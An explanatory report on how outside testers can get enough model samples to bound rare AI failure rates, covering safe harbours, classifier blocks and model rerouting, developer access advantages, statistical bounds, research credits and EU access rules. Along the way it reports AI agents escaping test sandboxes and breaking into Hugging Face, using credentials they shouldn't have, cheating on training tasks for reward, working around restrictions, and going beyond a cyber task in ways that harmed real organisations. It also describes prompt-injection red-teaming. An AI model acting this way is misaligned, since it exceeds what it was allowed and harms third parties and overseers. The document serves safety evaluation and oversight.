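### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies protect good-faith research with two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. The rules would require them to report a flaw promptly, avoid harming users and usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal and reinstate accounts it had closed by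 mistake. The company could not be the sole judge of whether someone had acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves under their protections for security research.

The legal commitment would cover only civil claims by the company. It could not protect a researcher from prosecution. This matters most for images and video, because in certain countries generating some images and videos is a crime whatever the purpose.

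The evidence behind the proposal is stronger on policies than on suspensions. Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven companies and found an appeals process at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They also knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't check those cases.

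Longpre and colleagues describe only one case of suspension. An artist found that Midjourney, an image generator, had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. The case shows that a company can shut out a critic, but it concerned copyright in images, not drawing thousands of samples from a language model. They also note that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

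Fear of suspension can distort research even if few researchers lose their accounts. In informal discussions, the paper's authors and their colleagues described an incentive to study milder problems and avoid the most dangerous ones. The paper acknowledges that these discussions left out people who had already given up on such research. If the pattern is general, the most harmful failures will get the least outside testing.

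OpenAI responded to a draft of the paper by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". According to a summary that some of the same researchers wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its API if researchers reported what they found, but made no explicit legal promise. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. But in February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

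At the end of 2026, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policies contain a general exemption for good-faith safety research. Anthropic allows security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test, and runs application-based programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI's usage policies don't mention its 2024 extension, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on unsolicited safety testing. A tester who wants to rely on that extension should ask OpenAI in writing whether it still applies. Davidson and colleagues suggest adding a standard "Research Use" addendum to providers' terms, which would permit genuine research under ethical oversight.

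### Why providers are cautious

If anyone could get an exemption from usage rules by claiming to be a researcher, the people those rules are meant to stop would benefit most. Misuse does happen. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American centre that handles child sexual abuse material. OpenAI restricts training on its outputs partly because a model trained on them can acquire the original model's abilities without its safeguards.

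Longpre and colleagues accept that distinguishing researchers from attackers is the main difficulty. Their legal safe harbour largely avoids this problem, because a court can examine a researcher's conduct afterwards and an attacker would gain no protection. The technical safe harbour is harder to offer, because a later review can restore an account that the provider closed by mistake but can't take back a weapon recipe that the model gave to the wrong person.

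One solution is to review researchers in advance. Longpre and colleagues propose that universities and other trusted organisations approve researchers, give them access through the organisation's own API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Advance review should suit rare-failure tests particularly well, because a valid test needs its prompts, sample size and stopping rule fixed beforehand anyway. The tester can send that plan to the provider with the request for permission.

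Permission to run the test doesn't guarantee that every request will reach the intended model, however.

### Blocked and rerouted samples

Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that flag certain kinds of content, on every request to its Fable models. In its apps, a weaker model from the Opus family answers most flagged requests by default. The table combines information from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and its guide for programmers, *Refusals and fallback*.

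| Flagged subject | Model that may answer instead | Charge for a block before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology and chemistry | Claude Opus 5 | Yes |
| Development of leading AI models | Claude Opus 5 | Yes |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | None | Yes |

On the API, a blocked request switches to another model only if the customer has turned that option on. Otherwise, the API returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", and with no text if the block came before any output. A test program that checks only for errors would send the empty text to the grader, which would probably mark it harmless, and the tester would count a sample that the model never produced.

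Such a block differs from a refusal that the model writes itself. If Fable declines a harmful request in its own words, the reply is a genuine harmless sample. Longpre and colleagues complained in 2024 that testers often couldn't tell whether a filter or the model had stopped a reply. Anthropic's stop reason now shows which one did, and a second field usually names the subject that triggered the block.

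A tester who turns switching on has to check which model wrote each reply. After a conversation switches to a second model, Anthropic may send later requests in that conversation directly to that model for about an hour. These replies lack the usual marker of a switch, although the response still names the model that answered. Someone who samples many continuations of one saved conversation could therefore collect an hour of replies from the wrong model. For a test of one model, it is simpler to leave switching off and count the blocks.

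Anthropic charges for early blocks in some categories to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose the categories where it measured few false alarms. At Fable 5.2's standard price, a blocked 500-token request costs 0.4 cents, so a tester would pay $12,000 for three million of them without learning how the model would have replied. Blocked requests also count towards the rate limits, even when they are free.

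The ban on extracting reasoning, which Anthropic also describes as a safeguard against distillation, can block a common research method. Testers often ask a model to think in a marked section of its reply, partly to see whether it suspects a test. Anthropic may block such a prompt because it asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning. The company recommends asking for a short explanation or using the API's summary of the reasoning, but a summary may omit the remark the tester was looking for.

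Anthropic describes these safeguards as intentionally broad. In the comments under *Model access for third-parties*, one researcher reports being blocked after asking Fable about an essay's claim that the human brain is undertrained. Another says cybersecurity safeguards had been "a huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems, including on Opus 4.8.

Agent tests are especially likely to trigger the classifiers, which check everything the model reads, including files and search results. If each step had a 0.5% chance of triggering a block, 39% of 100-step runs would contain at least one. When an app switches models partway through, it keeps using the second model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. A run that starts on Fable can therefore end with a decision by Opus.

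### Safeguards that testers could not see

For a short time in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that testers could not detect, which made it less effective on requests to develop leading AI models. According to Anthropic's report on the model, quoted in Willison (2026), these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and did not switch requests to another model. A tester would have received what looked like an ordinary reply and had no reason to exclude it from the results.

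WinBuzzer reported on 11 June that Anthropic had apologised after criticism and made these safeguards visible. Flagged requests would now switch openly to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has since replaced Opus 4.8 for this subject. A tester's record of blocked requests is therefore complete only if the provider discloses every kind of interference.

Visible switches to another model also caused problems for testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI in June 2026, reports that when Artificial Analysis ran its main index on Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks instead. Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. An average over all subjects can therefore look normal even when a test of the most dangerous subjects gets almost no answers from the model.

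Vals AI published its scores in two ways. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus answered the questions Fable refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong. Opus therefore supplied the right answer to about 38% of the questions in a score listed under Fable's name. In a safety test, harmless replies from Opus could likewise inflate the count of clean samples.

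The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and replies for 30 days. A safety tester with secret prompts faces the same choice between letting Anthropic store them and not running the test.

### The product and the model beneath it

A test through the normal API examines the whole product, both the model and the safeguards around it. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 prompts, the classifiers block some of them, and the grader finds no failures in the replies to the rest. The table shows what the tester can conclude if the block rate is 10%, close to the average in Artificial Analysis's index, or 99%, as it might be for biology.

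| Claim | 10% blocked | 99% blocked |
|---|---|---|
| How often the product gives a harmful reply | At most 1 in 1,000 | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| How often the model fails on unblocked prompts | At most 1 in 900 | At most 9.5% |
| How often the model would fail on all the prompts without safeguards | At most about 11% | No useful limit |

In a test of the product, a block counts as a success because the user gets nothing harmful. If another model answers instead, the tester has to grade that reply too, since the user receives it. In a test of the underlying model, a blocked prompt is a missing sample. The last row shows the worst case, in which the model would have failed on every blocked prompt. This assumption may be far too pessimistic, but the tester has no evidence against it, and the blocked prompts are probably the ones most likely to produce a failure.

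Blocks partway through a reply cause a worse error because they can depend on what the model has written. Suppose a model starts to give a harmful answer in 10 of 10,000 samples, and a classifier cuts off all ten. Anthropic advises customers to discard partial replies, which is sensible for an ordinary application. A tester who did so would be left with 9,990 harmless samples and would report a failure rate below 1 in 3,330, when the true rate was 1 in 1,000.

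It is safer to count a reply that the classifier cut off as a possible failure until someone has read the part that arrived. If all ten cut-off replies count as failures, the upper bound is about 1 in 590. A test of the product also has to grade the partial text, because users can read it before the classifier cuts the reply off.

The product's failure rate can change even if the model doesn't, because the provider can adjust the classifiers at any time. Anthropic updated its biology classifier on 6 August 2026 in its own apps and API, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services to follow. Before those services got the update, the same request to the same model could have produced different results depending on where the customer bought access. A claim about the product's failure rate should therefore give the dates and the service as well as the model's name.

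Claims about what would happen if the safeguards failed, or about versions with fewer safeguards, require tests of the model itself. A METR employee writes in a comment on *Model access for third-parties* that permanent Fable safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well models do AI research. According to another comment there, evaluators under the European Union's code of practice are supposed to get versions with minimal safeguards. Ordinary customers have no such right, and a larger query budget doesn't make up for that if the safeguards block their requests.

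## What developers can sample that outside testers cannot

A developer can switch off its own safeguards, test a model before release and draw samples without a monthly spending cap. Contracted evaluators get some of these advantages, and ordinary customers get very few.

| | Developer | Contracted evaluator | Ordinary customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per sample | The cost of the computing | Depends on the agreement | List price |
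| Speed | Whatever capacity the company sets aside | Often a rate-limited connection shared with other testers | The limits of a usage tier |
| Unreleased versions | Yes, including versions from partway through training | Sometimes | No |
| Versions without safeguards | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Weights and token probabilities | Both | Rarely | No weights, and probabilities for only some models |
| Real traffic | Yes | Only what the developer shares | Own use and public collections |
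| Time | From training until long after release | Days or weeks before release | From release until the developer withdraws the model |

A reference sample on Claude Fable 5.2 costs a customer 2.2 cents as a batch request. If Anthropic makes a profit on batch requests, the sample costs the company less, but outsiders can't tell how much less. Anthropic charges the same for Mythos 5.2, so approved organisations pay no premium for access with fewer safeguards.

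Developers also have more control over what the model reads and writes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes tests that start with part of the model's reply, or even its reasoning, already written. Customers can't write the reasoning, and Anthropic generally doesn't let them start a reply for the model to finish on Claude Opus 4.6 or newer models. They therefore can't use two of the sample-saving methods on these models, grouping partial replies and searching the tree of possible replies, because both have to continue a reply from a chosen point. A developer with the weights can also sample from a less safe copy of the model. Angell and colleagues did this and matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

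Developers can also sample from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a great many tasks and gets rewards for success, and the developer can search the records of those attempts, which customers never see. Anthropic sampled attempts at every step of Mythos 5.1's training. On a large family of coding tasks, the model earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of attempts, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. At a rate of 0.06%, finding ten examples takes about 17,000 attempts.

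### How many samples developers take

Developers' published sample counts are fairly small, although people sometimes describe their sampling as unlimited. Anthropic's broadest test of behaviour puts each model through about 4,100 sessions. In each one, a second model acts as an investigator, which sets up a simulated situation, plays the user or supplies tools, and can restart the conversation dozens of times. A third model scores the result. The sessions draw on about 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten. Five months earlier, the same kind of audit of Claude Mythos Preview used 2,300 sessions and about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on that model's system card.

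If a behaviour appears in none of 4,100 sessions, the upper bound on its rate is 1 in 1,370 by the rule of three. A more cautious calculation counts only the distinct scenarios, which raises the bound to 1 in 700. Both bounds apply to scenarios that Anthropic chose because they were revealing or dangerous, not because they were typical.

An outsider could afford a test of this size. If each session cost about as much as the 100-step agent run priced earlier, 4,100 sessions would cost about $32,000, not counting the investigator and the judge. So the developer's advantage here is mainly the version it tests and the tools it can use. Some of Anthropic's sessions include copies of its internal code or start from real sessions by its employees.

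The whole alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 used tens of thousands of targeted transcripts, and experts read hundreds of them. Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft, and the review noted thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that for the rarest, "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well", and called this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests.

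Developers also run short of time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a review that began after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had about 141,000 transcripts to check and wanted to publish quickly, so it had AI agents search them. That search missed the fourth incident, a break-in from January. Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months when it noticed the gap in August, while collecting material to share with METR. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, points out that nobody had discovered the break-in before then.

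New releases add to the pressure. Between the start of September and mid-November 2026, Anthropic published system cards for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, each with new results. Computing capacity is also limited, and a chip running tests can't train the next model or serve customers at the same time.

Developers already have far more samples in their records. Anthropic's second, wider search covered about 481 million transcripts. Generating that many reference samples at the batch price would cost a customer about $10.6 million, and many of the transcripts were probably much longer than a reference sample.

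But a developer still has to grade the replies in its records. Checking a billion replies a day with the cheap model grader from the earlier cost example would cost $1.1 million a day at list price. If the grader flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, it would also produce a million false alarms a day. A developer's own costs are lower than list price, but it would probably still have to check only a share of the replies or start with a crude filter, as Anthropic did.

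### How to read a developer's percentage

Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic had weakened the sandbox for this test. Readers need the number of runs, the interval around each figure and the source of the scenarios to interpret these percentages.

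The number of runs determines how precise 3.1% is. Three cases in 97 runs would give an exact 95% interval of 0.6% to 8.8%. With 31 cases in 1,000 runs, the interval would be 2.1% to 4.4%, and with 310 in 10,000 it would be 2.8% to 3.5%. These intervals assume independent runs.

The improvement since Mythos 5 is large enough to confirm with a few dozen runs of each model. But a tester would need about 120,000 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of confirming that Mythos 5.2 does this less often than Opus 5.5. Unless the samples are much larger than system cards usually report, readers should treat those two models as equal on this test.

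"3.1% of scenarios" is also ambiguous. If Anthropic ran each scenario once, 3.1% is the violation rate per run. If it ran each scenario ten times and counted those with at least one violation, the rate per run could be only about 0.3%.

The scenarios matter even more, because a weakened sandbox gives the model an opening that most real tasks don't. The 3.1% therefore doesn't estimate how often the behaviour happens in ordinary use. If one real task in 10,000 offered a similar opening, and the model behaved the same way there, the rate in ordinary use would be about 3 in a million. Outside testers don't know how common such openings are.

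Another result from the Fable 5.1 card shows how much the choice of tasks can change a rate. Anthropic searched its training records for cases in which a model looked for or used credentials it shouldn't have. On a fixed set of older tasks, every model's rate was below 0.01%, and Mythos 5.1 had no cases. Across all of Mythos 5.1's training tasks, including newer ones, its rate was 0.43%.

Some published figures include counts, so a reader can calculate a bound. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. An attacking program made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Safeguards sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable answered the other 2,826 itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 940 on the success rate. But if attempts in the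 same scenario nearly always have the same outcome, the 2,826 answers count as at most 40 samples, and the bound is about 7%. Both bounds apply only to attacks that the safeguards let through.

### Which figures a customer could check

Some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks opened on a login page without giving the model a password, and the model learned to guess common ones. When Anthropic ran a new test with the same kind of login page, every Claude model it tried attempted to guess the password in 100% of runs. Mythos 5.1 tried something more serious in about 20% of runs. A customer could easily set up a similar task and would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the more serious attempts in 14 runs, but only the developer could trace the guessing back to the training tasks.

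The 3.1% sandbox figure is harder to reproduce but still feasible. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, and the test needs only an ordinary task and a sandbox with a flaw, not a harmful request. At about $8 a run, a tester would spend around $760 for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and about $2,500 to see it ten times. However, the tester's own sandbox would probably give a different rate from Anthropic's, and Fable's cybersecurity safeguards could interrupt some of the runs.

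| Developer's figure | What a check requires | Could a customer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Models guess passwords in 100% of runs | A task with a login page and no password | Yes, in a few runs |
| Mythos 5.2 goes outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios | A weakened sandbox and about 320 runs | Roughly, with Fable 5.2 |
| Fable 5.2's safeguards block about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's | Traffic from Anthropic's apps | Only for the customer's own prompts |
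| Mythos 5.1 cheats successfully in 0.06% of training attempts | Training records | No |
| Awareness of a test influences a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts | Tools that read the model's internal computations | No |
| Mythos 5.1 works around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions | Records of employees' use | No |

Most of the figures that customers can check are therefore for common behaviours. Figures for the rarest behaviours come from training records and internal traffic, so readers have to rely on the developer's description of how it got them. That description can be unclear. cheema read the system card closely and still found the wording about the 43% confusing and the disclosure incomplete.

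Customers also cannot test a model without its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes agent tests run without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products, and an influence-campaign test run on a version with reduced safety training. Anthropic also switched off Opus 5.5's safeguards to compare how well it and Mythos 5.2 find software flaws.

### Rare events in real use

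A developer with enough traffic can find rare failures without writing any prompts. The figure of "fewer than 0.01%" for Mythos 5.1 came from an automated system that checks completions after the model produces them. These completions came from internal tests as well as employees' work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring of internal use.

Readers can use the published rates to estimate the minimum number of completions checked. Anthropic reports harmless but erratic behaviour in fewer than 0.001% of completions, such as the model resetting a counter after claiming that a user, whose name it had made up, had praised it. The card describes at least four cases of erratic behaviour, so the system must have checked more than 400,000 completions, and the real number could be far higher. The percentage covers only what the system flagged.

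By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Both OpenAI and outsiders have revealed such incidents. While investigating the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found more cases of agents that had escaped their test environments, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*.

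Outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI's agents to a German-language coding wiki, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Fortune (2026) reported on outside data that linked the agents to more websites. For example, Vanderbilt University's public statistics page showed that agents had requested a single news page tens of thousands of times.

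Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 19 cases without knowing how many agent runs OpenAI checked. Nineteen cases in ten million runs would be about 1 in 500,000, while 19 in ten billion would be about 1 in 500 million.

The count is also uncertain. OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the wiki incident because it was similar to ones it had already shared, so a list of published cases may leave out repeats of the same problem. It is also unclear whether 15,000 edits should count as one failure or thousands. According to CTech, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that the company later planned a voluntary reporting framework. For now, the 19 cases prove that the behaviour happens and give a minimum count, but we can't use them to compare how often different companies' agents misbehave.

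Anthropic's first search comes closer to giving a rate because the total number of runs is known. The search found three incidents involving six of 141,006 runs, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue*. That is about 1 in 23,500 runs, with an exact 95% interval from 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800.

This interval is too narrow, because the six runs came from three incidents and so weren't independent. The search also missed some transcripts, and the runs involved several different models. Anthropic selected runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. If only some of them had a connection, the rate among the connected runs was higher. The figure therefore describes Anthropic's past tests better than it predicts what any one model would do.

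### Evaluators under contract

Contracted evaluators can sometimes test model versions that customers can't, but often with a small query budget. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage caps.

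Suppose the connection allows 800,000 output tokens a minute, as Anthropic's Scale tier does for Fable 5.2, and five testers share it equally for five days. If they use it around the clock and each agent run takes 100,000 output tokens, each tester gets about 11,500 runs. If those runs are independent and none shows the failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 3,800. With runs ten times as long, the bound rises to about 1 in 380. Any time the testers spend fixing their software or waiting for access raises these bounds.

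Building a hard enough test can cost more than running it. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked to build a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, about as much as all the samples in the one-in-a-million test on Fable 5.2. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet, which would risk more break-ins like those of that summer.

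Evaluators also depend on the developer's goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies share their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing periods and limited access to this dependence. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. They can also strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Readers may therefore not know whether an evaluator has softened or withheld a bad result.

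Outsiders often can't tell which evaluators have access without safeguards. In the comments under *Model access for third-parties*, a METR employee writes that, to their knowledge, the organisation has disclosed its access only for models it has already reported on, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its reports always state which version it tested. Other commenters disagree about whether evaluators should disclose more. One thinks silence is reasonable, because developers might be less willing to grant special access if other organisations then asked for it too. Another replies that developers can easily refuse such requests, and that evaluators shouldn't avoid raising problems with access just to spare developers the trouble.

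Safeguards can also use up a contracted evaluator's samples. In an earlier version of Gray Swan's coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, which left only 369 answers from Fable. Anthropic included these switches to Opus on purpose, because users experience them too. Gray Swan also discovered that some runs in previous system cards were mislabeled, because a change in the API's default settings had turned reasoning on in tests meant to run without it.

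### Why volume doesn't replace outsiders

A developer can draw millions of samples and still miss a failure that its prompts never trigger. Anthropic acknowledges in Mythos 5.1's system card that external evaluators, not its own tests, caught the recent incidents.

The UK AI Security Institute found one such failure with very few samples. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with an exact 95% interval of about 10% to 36%. At a rate of 21%, 13 runs would have given a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs had found a rate thousands of times lower,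 although the two figures cover different models, tasks and kinds of misconduct. The institute had an advantage because its task gave the model both a reason and an opportunity to misbehave.

An outsider's different setup can also cause accidents. All four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

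Outsiders also give developers a reason to look again at their own records, as Anthropic did when it prepared transcripts for METR. Another partner tested Fable 5.1 in a sandbox that let the model send code to a compiler (a program that prepares code to run) outside the sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it wasn't supposed to see. The partner then searched its own older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, and the partner fixed the flaw. Anthropic's 4,100 audit sessions could have revealed this failure only if some of them had given the model a similar way to reach outside the sandbox.

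## Ways to give outside testers a larger budget

Ruling out a failure rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many samples, so a slightly larger budget hardly helps. Several arrangements could give outside testers hundreds of thousands of extra samples, or let them learn more from each one. Some make testers more dependent on the developer, and others increase the risk to the model or the public.

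### Credits and payment

Developers give some researchers free API use. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits through its Researcher Access Program and favours early-stage researchers with little money or institutional support. The credits cover only publicly available models and expire after 12 months, and OpenAI doesn't renew them.

Anthropic's *AI for Science program* offers credits mainly for the life sciences. The maximum was $20,000 when applications opened, according to the University of British Columbia's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program suits safety work better. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* offers credits and higher rate limits to academics, including PhD students, but states no amount.

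The table converts these sums into reference samples, with 500-token prompts and 1,000-token replies, and assumes that the credits cover half-price batch requests.

| Credits | Reference samples | Failure rate that a clean result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, $1,000 on GPT-6.2 Astra | 45,500 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Google, each $1,000 on Gemini 4 Neon | 121,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Anthropic, $20,000 on Claude Fable 5.2 | 909,000 | 1 in 300,000 |

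OpenAI's grant is useful for testing single replies, but it would have to be 66 times larger to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. It is much less useful for testing agents, because at $8 a run, $1,000 pays for 125 runs, which are enough to rule out only failure rates above 2.4%.

The grants can also arrive too late. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and may take another four weeks to pay out, so a researcher who just misses a review could wait about four months. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in less time. Applicants for the separate Google Cloud research credits have to submit a proposal and a cost estimate, and Google decides within six to eight weeks, according to its *Application guidelines*.

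Credits don't help if the rate limit stays low. In the forum post *Rate Limit Increase for Academic Use*, researchers ask Google to raise their limit on queued tokens from 3 million to 1 billion and say Google hadn't answered their earlier requests. If only prompts count towards that limit, the queue could then hold two million reference samples instead of 6,000.

A grant also doesn't permit every kind of test. OpenAI lists misuse and red-teaming among the subjects it wants researchers to study, but its usage policies, including the ban on unsolicited safety testing, still apply to them. Google can withdraw its credits at its discretion. A tester who plans to search for harmful replies should therefore get written approval of the plan along with the money.

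Vetted access removes some safeguards but doesn't give testers more samples. At the standard price of GPT-6 Cyber, $1,000 buys about 9,100 reference samples, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 3,000.

Contracted evaluators can get much more help, but with more conditions. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all of them payment, credits or both, regardless of the result, though some decline the money. The evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications. Contract excerpts published by OpenAI treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so even an evaluator who drew three million samples from a pre-release version could need the company's permission to report a single failure.

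Anthropic also funds individual researchers through its Fellows Program, which started with 10 to 15 places, each with six months of funding and an Anthropic mentor. If a fellow tested Claude, readers would have to bear in mind that Anthropic had paid and advised the tester.

A common fund would make evaluators less dependent on the company they are testing. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into one, starting through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The $660,000 for a one-in-10-million test would be a small sum for such companies. But evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole unless someone outside it decided who got the money. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties, and that staff wait before moving between AI companies and the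 organisations that audit them.

### What access standards require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has republished, developers who sign the Code agree to have qualified outsiders test their most advanced models before release, unless a model is similar to one already found acceptably safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator.

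After release, signatories also agree to give "an adequate number" of outside evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, including any written reasoning the models produce. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' prompts or replies without permission. They also promise a limited safe harbour, under which they won't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. They normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

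The Code calls for "adequate compute budgets" that allow long runs and repeats, but it doesn't give a number of queries. It mentions rate limits as something to adjust so that a test brings out what the model can do. The only relevant number it gives is a testing period of at least 20 business days. How rare a failure an evaluator can rule out in those four weeks depends on the sampling rate. At 800 reference samples a minute, the limit on Anthropic's Scale tier, an evaluator could draw 32 million samples and rule out failure rates above about 1 in 11 million. At ten a minute, the evaluator would get about 400,000 samples and could rule out only rates above about 1 in 134,000.

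The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The standard also recommends giving them, where relevant, the system prompt, the developer's test results and information about training and known weaknesses. An evaluator could argue that access is insufficient if it allows too few samples to test the claim, but the conditions that Charnock and colleagues cite don't include a specific number of queries.

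Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, matched to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. These levels also don't specify how many queries testers can make. The last column of the table applies the levels to the sampling methods described earlier.

| Level | Access to the model | Time | Use in a search for rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|
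| AL1 | Queries, versions from partway through training, a version without refusal training, written reasoning, classifiers on or off | At least 20 business days | Ordinary sampling without blocked requests |
| AL2 | AL1 plus log-probabilities, a choice of sampling method, fine-tuning and classifier responses | At least 20 business days | Some forecasts and searches that use token probabilities |
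| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, training with a custom objective and full access to classifiers | More than 20 business days | Sampling from an altered, less safe version |

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers could offer AL2 now, and that log-probabilities could partly make up for a short testing period because evaluators would need fewer samples. As of their January 2026 paper, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

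Deeper access mostly helps testers find failures and measure how common they are. When testers find no failures, it does little to lower the upper bound they can guarantee on the failure rate, which still depends on the number of ordinary samples.

A fairly small addition to an API could greatly reduce the number of queries that forecasts need. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) recommended research APIs that show the model's scores for possible tokens and keep old versions available. They describe a feature called scoring, which gives the probability of tokens the researcher chooses. If researchers could also supply the start of a reply, they could calculate how likely the model is to write a particular harmful sentence. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues would then need only one pass through the model per prompt,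 instead of many samples.

A reader can judge a query budget only if the report states it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish the number of turns, tokens and attempts, and the time and cost. In one of its examples, a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. The playbook covers tests of what models can do and how well safeguards work, but does not cover how outsiders should test for misconduct such as cheating or sabotage. Under the Code, developers also have to tell the EU's AI Office what access and resources they gave evaluators, so the office could compare budgets between companies.

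Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by demanding access to them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation and request access through an API. Testers might then no longer depend on a developer's prices or willingness to cooperate, but the Commission would still have to decide how many samples to request. The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft that is not yet law, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

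### Pooling results

Testers can also combine their samples. Suppose ten groups each draw 30,000 samples and none finds a failure. Each group alone can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but their combined 300,000 samples rule out 1 in 100,000. At Fable 5.2's batch price, each group pays $660, which a grant the size of OpenAI's would cover.

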